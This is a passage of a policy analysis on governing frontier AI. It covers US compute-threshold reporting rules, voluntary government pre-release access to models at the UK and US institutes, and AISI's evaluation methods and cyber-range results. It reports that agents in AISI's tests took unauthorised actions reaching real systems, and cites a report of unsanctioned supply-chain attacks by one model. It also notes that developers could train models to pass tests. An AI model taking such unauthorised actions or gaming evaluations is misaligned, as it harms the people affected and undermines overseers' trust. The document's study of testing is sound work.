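In September the Bureau referred to the exercise as a "pilot survey" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The fullest official account of the results came on 30 October 2024, in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). It states that companies had notified the Commerce Department of three things:

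- the results of their red-team safety tests;
- their plans to train powerful models;
- the large computing clusters they possessed.

This shows that the government received information it had not previously had a legal right to demand regularly. It shows little else. The White House did not name the companies or say how many had replied. It did not describe any test results, or say whether any had worried officials or changed a decision. It also left out the security of model weights, which the order had required companies to report on, perhaps for brevity or because the replies were too sensitive to mention.

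The Bureau's figures make the reference to red-team results harder to interpret. In its September notice, it estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and wrote that the lowest threshold was above all or virtually all models in use. If so, red teams had few or no finished models above 10²⁶ operations to test. The White House did not say whether the results concerned models still in development or smaller models that companies had reported on voluntarily.

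Officials may still have learned a good deal. In 2023 they had lacked a list of planned training runs and existing clusters, which a developer could supply before finishing a model. Kolt and colleagues had recommended giving the details of training runs only to government, so secrecy was to be expected. But it prevents outsiders from judging whether the reports were accurate or whether anyone used them. The administration could have published the number of companies that reported, or a summary of the kinds of danger that red teams had found, without exposing any company's secrets.

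### The rule that Commerce proposed

On 9 September 2024 the Bureau proposed to turn the pilot into a permanent system. It would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres would also have been covered if they crossed the thresholds. Steptoe noted that the proposal did not mention subsidiaries, which suggested that a US company's separately incorporated foreign subsidiary might not have to report.

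The procedure had several steps:

1. Four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, a covered company would email the Bureau if it was carrying out a large training run or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months.
2. The Bureau would reply with detailed questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If the Bureau wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days, with the option of asking for more.
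4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, and could then stop.

The questions would cover the three subjects in the order and a fourth that the Bureau added, for any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. The Bureau's notice presented the fourth as something the order required, but section 4.2 contains no such item. The addition was still useful, because it would have let officials ask about a danger that nobody had thought of in 2023. It would also have partly made up for the order's weak wording on red-teaming, although a company could still have answered that it had not looked for a given danger.

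The Bureau also proposed to change the technical conditions:

| Condition | Order of October 2023 | Rule proposed in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | Over 10²⁶ operations | A training run of over 10²⁶ operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | Over 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity |
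| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the machines | One data centre | No such condition |

The sparsity wording would have resolved the ambiguity about how many chips triggered reporting by setting the higher number, so the owner of 70,000 H100s would not have had to report. The higher network speed would also have excluded some clusters. Removing the single-data-centre condition would have brought others in, because a company could no longer have avoided reporting by spreading one cluster over neighbouring buildings.

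Six months' notice would have given officials a good view of large projects, which companies plan well ahead, but it would have been less effective for runs decided on at short notice. Suppose a developer with a cluster at the threshold decides on 20 April to start training on 1 May. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run reaches 10²⁶ operations around 30 May. The developer's next notification is due on 15 July, and even if the Bureau sends its questions that day, the answers may not arrive until the middle of August. The developer could have released the model in June without breaking the rule. The proposal also didn't require companies to tell the government immediately if someone stole a model's weights or a red team found something alarming.

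The Bureau expected the system to take 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's work. Winter and Bullock's estimate of one email every few months per company was too low because it included the notifications but not the answers to the questions. Still, eight weeks of one employee's time is trivial for companies that spend huge sums on training.

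Critics and supporters of the proposal both commented on what it might miss. Omaar argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that computing thresholds could overlook high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The worry about overlooked models proved better founded. The rule would have left developers free to publish their weights, and an open-source project that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can probably also cover the cost of answering questions. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, recommended a voluntary route for individual employees and third parties to report to the Bureau.

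That recommendation addressed a weakness in the proposed rule, which would have made officials depend on the company for both the initial notification and the answers to their questions. The rule gave employees no channel for telling officials if they thought the company had described a test result too favourably. The Defense Production Act would have allowed inspections and sworn testimony, but the Bureau planned to rely on written answers.

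As Steptoe pointed out, the proposal gave the Bureau no power to make a company change anything. But it advised that companies might still want to review their security and testing before answering, since the government's analysis of the answers could affect later policy. Anderljung and Korinek had predicted this indirect effect, which here depended on companies expecting a later policy.

### Revocation

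President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and just under a year after the Bureau issued its survey. That month, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many of the rules the order had called for remained in place until agencies rescinded them. But the quarterly reporting rule had only been proposed, so it bound nobody. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as not finalised, based on a copy from 15 November 2024. In 2026, Winter and Bullock still described it as a rule that would have required reports.

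The power to run industrial surveys came from the Defense Production Act, so it remained after Trump revoked the order. The revocation removed the instruction to use that power on AI developers, and with it the prospect of regular updates. Updates mattered because a list of training runs planned for 2024 was of little use for finding out what companies were training a year later.

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department kept the replies, shared them with other agencies or used them later, because the official accounts of the survey all date from before the revocation. The confidentiality rule in section 705 does not depend on Biden's order, so it would still have restricted publication.

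In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, the Bureau reused the reporting threshold in a stricter rule, which placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would have started from a presumption that they should refuse an export licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. The White House had chosen the threshold as an interim trigger for reporting, but under the new rule whether a company could send a model abroad would have depended on it. The threshold's inaccuracy would have mattered much more in an export control, because the developer of a harmless model above it could have lost foreign customers, where previously it only had to answer some questions. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced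 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

### How well did the threshold identify important models?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, persuaded many people that governments needed to pay attention to AI. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a fifth of the American threshold, but enough to count as a model with systemic risk under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The White House had intended to exclude existing models, but as a result the government could not use the order's model threshold to obtain test results for the strongest model then on the market.

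Later models did exceed the order's reporting threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok-3, which it released in February 2025. A cluster at the order's separate threshold for computing clusters, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would have needed about 133 days for that training run. The prediction that the next generation would be reportable was therefore right for at least one developer, but Grok-3 came out a month after the order was revoked. If the reporting system had continued, officials would have been entitled to Grok-3's test results and a description of how xAI protected the weights.

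Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If so, a government that ranked the two models by training compute would have paid more attention to the older, weaker one.

Caputo had warned about this sort of reversal. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. For several years, they improved their models mainly by making this stage larger. These gains followed "scaling laws", which relate a model's errors in predicting text to the amounts of compute and data used. A regulator that knew the size of a planned run could therefore roughly forecast how good the model would be, and only a handful of companies could afford the largest runs.

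That relationship depends on a supply of new text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, and reports that leading models used around 15 trillion. If developers increase parameters and tokens in the same proportion, a tenfold rise in compute needs about 3.2 times as many tokens. Two such increases would take a model from 15 trillion tokens to 150 trillion, and a third would take it to about 470 trillion, more than the estimated supply. Some companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs well before that point. Grok-3 suggests that at least one developer was still scaling up, and Caputo acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether a limit was near.

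Meanwhile, developers had found other ways to improve a model after pretraining. They could train it further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to difficult problems, or let it do more computation on each question before answering. The two methods raise different problems for a compute threshold.

The proposed rule counted the compute used for further training. The Bureau defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after pretraining. But it was unclear whether developers had to add up the compute from separate stages. The order covered any model "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests a total across all stages, while the proposed rule covered any "training run" above that figure. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ for later training would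 have exceeded the threshold in total, at 1.2 × 10²⁶. It could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold, and that it owed no report.

Neither text counted the computation used to run a model after training. A developer could make a model considerably more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, without increasing its training compute. In an early, small example, GPT-3 improved when users asked it to reason in steps.

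Developers may also respond to a threshold by staying just under it. Morrison Foerster expected some to do so, and compared this with Nvidia designing chips that fell just below an earlier export restriction. A company that wanted to avoid sharing sensitive information could stop a run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and lose very little performance.

The Commerce Secretary could have corrected these faults, because the order allowed the Secretary to redefine the technical conditions at any time. But the Bureau was mainly concerned with the number of companies above the threshold, which it expected to grow as the technology advanced, and it suggested that updates might limit that growth. If smaller training runs were starting to produce stronger models, it would have been better to lower the threshold or add a test of capability. Either change would have brought in more companies, each of which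 would have spent a few hundred hours a year on reporting, by the Bureau's estimate.

Caputo still valued compute thresholds because they had kept the burden on a few wealthy companies and away from ordinary users, and he wanted governments to track data, computation at the time of use and new algorithms as well. The cluster duty in section 4.2 already went some way towards this. A large cluster can be used to pretrain a model, train it further or run it for customers, so reports of where such clusters are remain informative when developers change their methods. These reports don't show what anyone is building there, so officials still have to ask the developer.

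## How did governments get access to unreleased models, and how secure was it?

The American duty to report lasted about a year. Government testing, which depended on the companies' consent, survived a change of government in both countries and was still going on in December 2026. But in September 2026 AISI did not get access to a major new model, and the White House reportedly asked two American developers to hold back other models until US officials had reviewed them.

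*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes access for governments, for independent evaluators who check a model's safety and security, and for the cybersecurity researchers and firms that defend computer systems. AISI fits these categories awkwardly because it does an evaluator's work but belongs to a state. A developer may welcome it as a skilled tester, while officials in Washington may see it as part of a foreign government.

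The version testers get also matters. Developers often run a model alongside classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's model with its cyber classifiers turned off to find out what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. Ordinary customers can't turn these off, so AISI needs the developer's help even with a model already on sale, and getting the model before its release is a further concession.

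### The promise at Bletchley Park

Britain's efforts to get access began with Sunak's taskforce. In June 2023 he told a technology conference in London that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Because of the word "or", a company could have kept this promise by giving officials priority access to a model it had already released.

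The government named the group the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into AISI in November, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 2 November, the last day of the summit, Sunak announced that governments and AI companies had agreed to test new models before their release.

The British government published a more modest written version as a chair's statement, which is a summary of a meeting by the person who ran it. It set out a plan to test models before and after deployment, with a role for governments, particularly where national security was at stake. No company signed a contract. The statement did not specify how long before a release testers would receive a model or which version they would get, and it set no penalty for a company that did not provide a model.

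The companies' other promises did not fill these gaps. In their voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, they agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, but a company could hire a private firm for the independent testing.

Sunak's listeners could reasonably expect AISI to see every important model before the public did. A company lawyer could just as reasonably read the chair's statement as an agreement to cooperate in general, but not to hand over any particular model. These different readings led to a public dispute within six months.

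### AISI's first year

In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading laboratories had not given AISI access to their models before release. The following month AISI stated that it had tested a model before deployment. Both accounts can be true, because one company may have given access when others had not. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, also published that May, announced test results, but these came from publicly available models and so do not show whether laboratories had given access before release.

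At the end of May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused pre-deployment access and to report its reasons. The committee described such a refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement, so it was holding the companies to Sunak's account of the agreement, which was stricter than the written one. Naming these developers would have been an easy way to put pressure on them, and it needed no new law. It would have worked less well on a company that could cite the chair's statement and say that it had never promised what the committee thought it had.

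Anthropic itself named one of the models tested. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, quotes a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that the company had worked with AISI on a pre-deployment test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released that model in June 2024, seven months after the summit.

*Our First Year*, a review by Oliver Ilott, AISI's director at the time, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, reports that the Institute had by then tested 16 models. That is a lot for a body that did not exist when the summit began. But the figure doesn't show how good AISI's access was, because at least some of its early tests were of models that anyone could use. Judging access would require knowing how many major models companies released that year, how many of them AISI saw before release, and how many days it had with each.

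AISI had no legal power over the companies, so it had to be useful to them. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to many of the developers. By October 2026 it had over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by Britain's AI minister (Narayan, 2026). A company that gives AISI access to a model gets free testing from people who can draw on classified expertise, and it can say that a government has tested its product.

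### The American agreements

The US government used the same method. In April 2024 the British AI Security Institute announced that it and its American counterpart had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. That August the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Jackson reports that these were not legally binding and covered access to models before and after public release. The US institute also planned to work with its British counterpart when giving the two companies feedback.

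The memoranda complemented the reporting duties in Biden's executive order, which had given officials no right to use the models themselves.

The voluntary arrangement outlasted the order. The institute continued under Trump and became CAISI in June 2025. In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five. These agreements provide for testing in classified settings and for testing models with reduced safeguards. Testers need classified settings to use secret details of weapons design, which they can't type into an ordinary commercial service. Reducing the safeguards helps them find out whether a model can answer questions it would normally refuse.

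An agency can have good access to models and still be a weak institution. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) describes an agency with $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. It hired a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, so people outside government could no longer read its findings, and members of Congress were asking why. By November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the agency's staff to report to it informally. Some observers thought this might bring the agency more attention and money, while others feared that officials would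 alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry.

### How AISI went without Mythos 5.1

In the summer of 2026 British ministers still thought the voluntary system was working. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July that AISI received pre-deployment access to the recent core frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He named three of the most important developers but did not say what access AISI had to models from others, such as Meta and xAI.

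On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the directive on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance. The directive can't have kept Mythos 5 from AISI for long, since AISI was testing the model in late July. But it showed that the US government could cut off foreign access to a model almost overnight, even if Anthropic wanted to cooperate with Britain.

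On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. AISI did not get access, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The article also relays a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access, and that British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

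That same week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested beforehand. So within days of each other, one leading American developer gave AISI its most powerful model and another did not, and because the system was voluntary, both had kept to its terms.

Anthropic's reasons are not entirely clear. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the company said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. That statement does not explain why organisations outside the US were excluded, and Bloomberg reported that AISI received no explanation.

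Parliament had some trouble finding out about this. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chaired the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and had not heard back until that week. AISI had then proposed a date when members would be away. In his letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He did not mention Mythos 5.1, and he may not have known that AISI had not had access to it.

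De Zoete acknowledged the gap in a letter to the committee later that month. He added that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra. Its "trusted relationships", he wrote, let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This defence is reasonable, because if several companies' models improve at about the same pace, testing one of them tells AISI something about the others. But it doesn't tell AISI whether another company's safeguards work, and the defence fails when a model AISI hasn't tested is well ahead of the rest.

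His letter also identified a developer and a model that AISI had not been able to test, which gave MPs part of what their colleagues had asked for in 2024. They got this information because a committee was asking questions and a newspaper was pursuing the story. No rule required AISI to tell Parliament when a company excluded it from testing.

### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official said that "they're American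 companies" and that this had been American policy for every new frontier model. A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried.

The official's explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, ahead of that model's release. American testers may have finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI some time, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested. The request might also explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, and Mint treats Anthropic as having complied with it. But Anthropic's own explanation is equally consistent with the company having decided by itself to keep the model in the United States.

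An American review need not prevent a British one, but AISI would have only the time between the end of the US review and the launch. If US officials finished the evening before the launch, AISI would have no time to test the model, even if everyone had done exactly what the White House asked. AISI's access would therefore depend on how quickly a foreign agency worked, and the American testing centre had a small fraction of AISI's budget and no permanent head.

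The US administration said it wanted to make sure that American models were secure before sharing them with partners, and events that summer had shown that testing itself could be dangerous. During AISI's own cyber tests in July, agents running on Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model took unauthorised actions, some of which reached real people and systems. AISI found no resulting harm, and American companies had had worse accidents in their own testing. These incidents justify careful rules for anyone testing a model with its safeguards off, but they are a weaker reason to give one country's testers access later than another's. The official quoted by Politico talked about the companies' nationality, not AISI's procedures.

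The news came at a bad moment for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who was at the United Nations that week promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. British officials played down the effect and said AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

### Access restored

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to the Straits Times' summary of the report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express notes that he did not list all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

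His statement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but Argon is a Google model. Google had also announced Argon almost two weeks earlier, though it restricted access at first, so the statement did not show that AISI had received the model in advance.

Better evidence about OpenAI came in December. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which it had tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. In *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports OpenAI's statement that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. So by November OpenAI was again giving AISI an unreleased model, with its cyber safeguards disabled. Neither this evidence nor Narayan's announcement confirmed that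 Anthropic had resumed giving AISI its unreleased models.

The public still had to wait for AISI's findings. AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model went on the market, and its report on the unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra 25 days after that model's launch. There may be good reasons for such delays, such as giving the developer time to fix a weakness. But a business deciding whether to use either model on the day of its release could not have read what AISI knew about it.

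The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying with restoring Britain's access, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but did not say the same about the next one.

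### How good a bargain was consent?

Governments secured voluntary access faster than they made binding rules. AISI announced a pre-deployment test six months after it was founded, and the US institute signed its first two agreements about six months after NIST formally set it up. The Commerce Department took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose a permanent reporting rule, and never finished it. In Britain, Labour ministers had talked about making the companies' commitments mandatory, but in November 2026 the country still had no law on frontier AI safety.

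Voluntary access may also have produced better tests than a hurried law would have. A company that wants the tests to succeed can turn off classifiers and explain odd results. A law written in 2023 might have required developers only to supply "the model", which would have let them supply the public version with all its safeguards running.

The weakness was that each release required a new decision. A company could decline because it was short of time, disliked the likely result or had drawn its list of partners narrowly, and AISI could do little except ask again. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026. More money makes AISI a more attractive partner, but it can't oblige a company to send a model and has no effect on an order from Washington.

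The risk was greatest for the models that most needed testing, because a government is more likely to restrict a model that is very good at attacking computer systems than one that summarises documents well. Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1 were all among the models that had prompted security concerns. AISI could therefore have kept access to most models and still missed the few that Britain most needed to understand.

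### Should AISI have a legal right to test?

The argument for a legal right of access dates back to early disappointment with the voluntary approach. *Safety first?*, published in May 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach, and for AISI to work with sector regulators on tests that reflect how people use a system.

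Narayan defended voluntary testing in the summer of 2026 but would not rule out a law, and in October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". That month the government proposed a new power in an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run tests themselves, with sanctions for those that refuse. The power could cover a developer if, for instance, an energy company or data centre used its model. It is less clear how the government could use it to test a model that had no customers yet, unless the developer was already supplying an older one.

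On 18 November Byrne's committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British law. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) said that voluntary cooperation had made AISI's "invaluable work" possible but "does not guarantee access to new models before release". The committee had heard developers promise not to release unsafe models. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the evidence also showed companies applying different safety thresholds and judging for themselves whether they had met them.

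In Casper and colleagues' terms, a duty to give access would be a process rule, and much of the case for waiting before setting limits therefore doesn't apply to it.

How much it would have helped depends on why AISI could not get a model:

| Reason | Example | Would a British duty to give access help? |
|---|---|---|
| The company would rather not share the model | Several laboratories, as Politico reported in April 2024 | Yes, if the company wants to do business in Britain |
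| The company offers the model only in the United States | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Only if the law also covers models that nobody in Britain can use |
| The US government asks the company to wait | OpenAI and Anthropic, September 2026 | Perhaps, since the company could reply that British law gave it no choice |
| A US legal order forbids foreign access | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | No |

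A statute would have dealt well with the problem of 2024 but much less well with those of 2026. The committee noted that companies based in the United States and China build most frontier models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain can influence these companies mainly through access to its market, and a company given contradictory orders by London and Washington would probably obey Washington and delay its British launch.

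Smith thinks this harm is already visible. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. The comparison suggests that companies sometimes hold products back from more heavily regulated markets. But Britain had no law requiring access for AISI when those releases were delayed or withheld, so the figure doesn't measure what such a law would add. Smith also complains that Parliament would have almost no time to examine a very broad power, which is a good argument for a narrower clause and a longer debate.

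Even a narrower clause would be hard to draft. eWeek says the law would have to specify whether testers examine only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. It would also have to specify how early the company must hand over the model and whether the safeguards are on. Developers and AISI currently agree on these details case by case. A company that resented the law could comply with its wording and offer no further help.

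Some supporters of legislation want AISI to become the regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes giving AISI authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models, and says the government has already promised to make it a statutory body. The committee preferred a separate regulator with powers to delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and wanted AISI to supply the technical evidence. The committee's version is more likely to preserve the cooperation that AISI depends on, because the people who ask a company to turn off its classifiers could not also ban its product. But companies would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator, and some would probably become more guarded with AISI's testers.

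## What can government testers learn before release?

Once a developer agrees to share a model, government testers have to decide what to test for and how thoroughly, often shortly before launch. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024 after a year of testing, explains the process from choosing risks to reporting results.

### Choosing what to test

AISI starts with "risk modelling", which means working out the steps by which a model could contribute to a particular harm. To test whether a model could help a novice do something dangerous, testers should ask it what a novice would ask, and AISI suggests taking the questions from recorded conversations. Tests for cyberattacks need to cover many separate skills, because AISI found that a model could do well in one area of hacking and badly in another. Because nobody can safely test whether a model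 would help cause a disaster, testers use harmless substitute tasks and ask experts whether success on them would carry over to the harmful task.

AISI uses four main kinds of test:

- automated question sets, which a second language model marks against experts' guidelines;
- agent tests, in which the model gets software tools and works through a task of many steps, such as finding a piece of data hidden in a computer system;
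- expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend time with the model and probe it more freely;
- human uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search.

Automated tests are quick and broad, but AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Uplift studies come closest to real use, but they are too slow to run for every danger.

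AISI therefore planned to test in three tiers, moving to the next only if the previous one produced something worrying. The first is automated and takes one or two weeks, including checks and reporting. The second adds some expert work and methods adapted to the particular model, and takes another one or two. The third, with full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, takes several weeks. If AISI ran the tiers in sequence and "several" meant at least three, a model that raised concerns in both of the first two tiers would need at least five weeks of testing, while one that raised none would need one or two. A developer that gives AISI two weeks with every model therefore does not allow enough time to fully test the worrying ones.

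To save time, AISI designs its tests and outlines its report before the model arrives. It also considered testing an earlier, similar version of a model, which a developer can supply sooner, but had not decided how similar the two versions must be.

### What kind of access?

The simplest form of access lets testers send a model queries and read its answers. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that AI safety institutes usually got no more than this, and could not examine the training data. Queries show what an ordinary customer would get, but not whether the model could answer the questions it refuses.

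AISI therefore asks for both the version the public will use and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers can use the helpful-only version to learn what someone might get from the model after breaking its safeguards, and the public version to learn how hard those safeguards are to break. AISI also wants to be able to switch individual safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model.

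Besides this technical access, AISI asks to talk with the developer's own testers before and during the evaluation about their results, the planned safeguards and the methods that bring out the model's best performance. These discussions save time and let AISI compare its results with the developer's. They could also make the evaluation less independent if AISI's testers end up examining only what the company has already examined.

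AISI wants companies to guarantee that they won't log its test questions, because a company that had them could train a model to pass the tests.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends partly on how well testers draw out its abilities, a process called elicitation. They try different instructions, give the model software tools, fine-tune it for the subject and break its safeguards. AISI admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match what a determined attacker might achieve. Testers can also overestimate a model by practising on the same tasks they later use to score it, so AISI keeps practice and scoring tasks separate.

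Test results also depend on how much computation the model is allowed to use. When AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on a simulated attack in 2026, the best were still improving at the limit. A published score therefore applies to a particular computing budget, and someone with more money might get better results from the same model.

AISI aims to report to the developer before a model's release, while there is time to fix a weak safeguard. In 2024 it was still working out how much of its method to reveal and how to disclose findings related to national security. The developer needs enough detail to fix the problem, but too much could let it adjust the model to the test.

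### Simulated attacks on company networks

Before April 2025 no model could solve AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each solved around 70 per cent of them. But each puzzle tests one skill, and a real attack requires many steps across many machines, so AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

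The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. The table includes later results on this and two other ranges.

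| Range | Model | Published in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April | 22 steps on average; finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | April | Did not finish |
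| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | Failed every attempt |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Finished in 12 of 12 attempts |

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the older version in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions had been equally good, chance would have given the newer one six or more of the nine total successes about 18 per cent of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one never did.

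A modest success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of independent attempts has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not conclude that the model could do this to well-defended ones.

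The AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to build a harder target with Zero Energy. It says the designers modelled likely threats, had the security design reviewed and planted no route to compromise. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also solved the range in every run it completed.

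Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that this did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### How fast are models improving?

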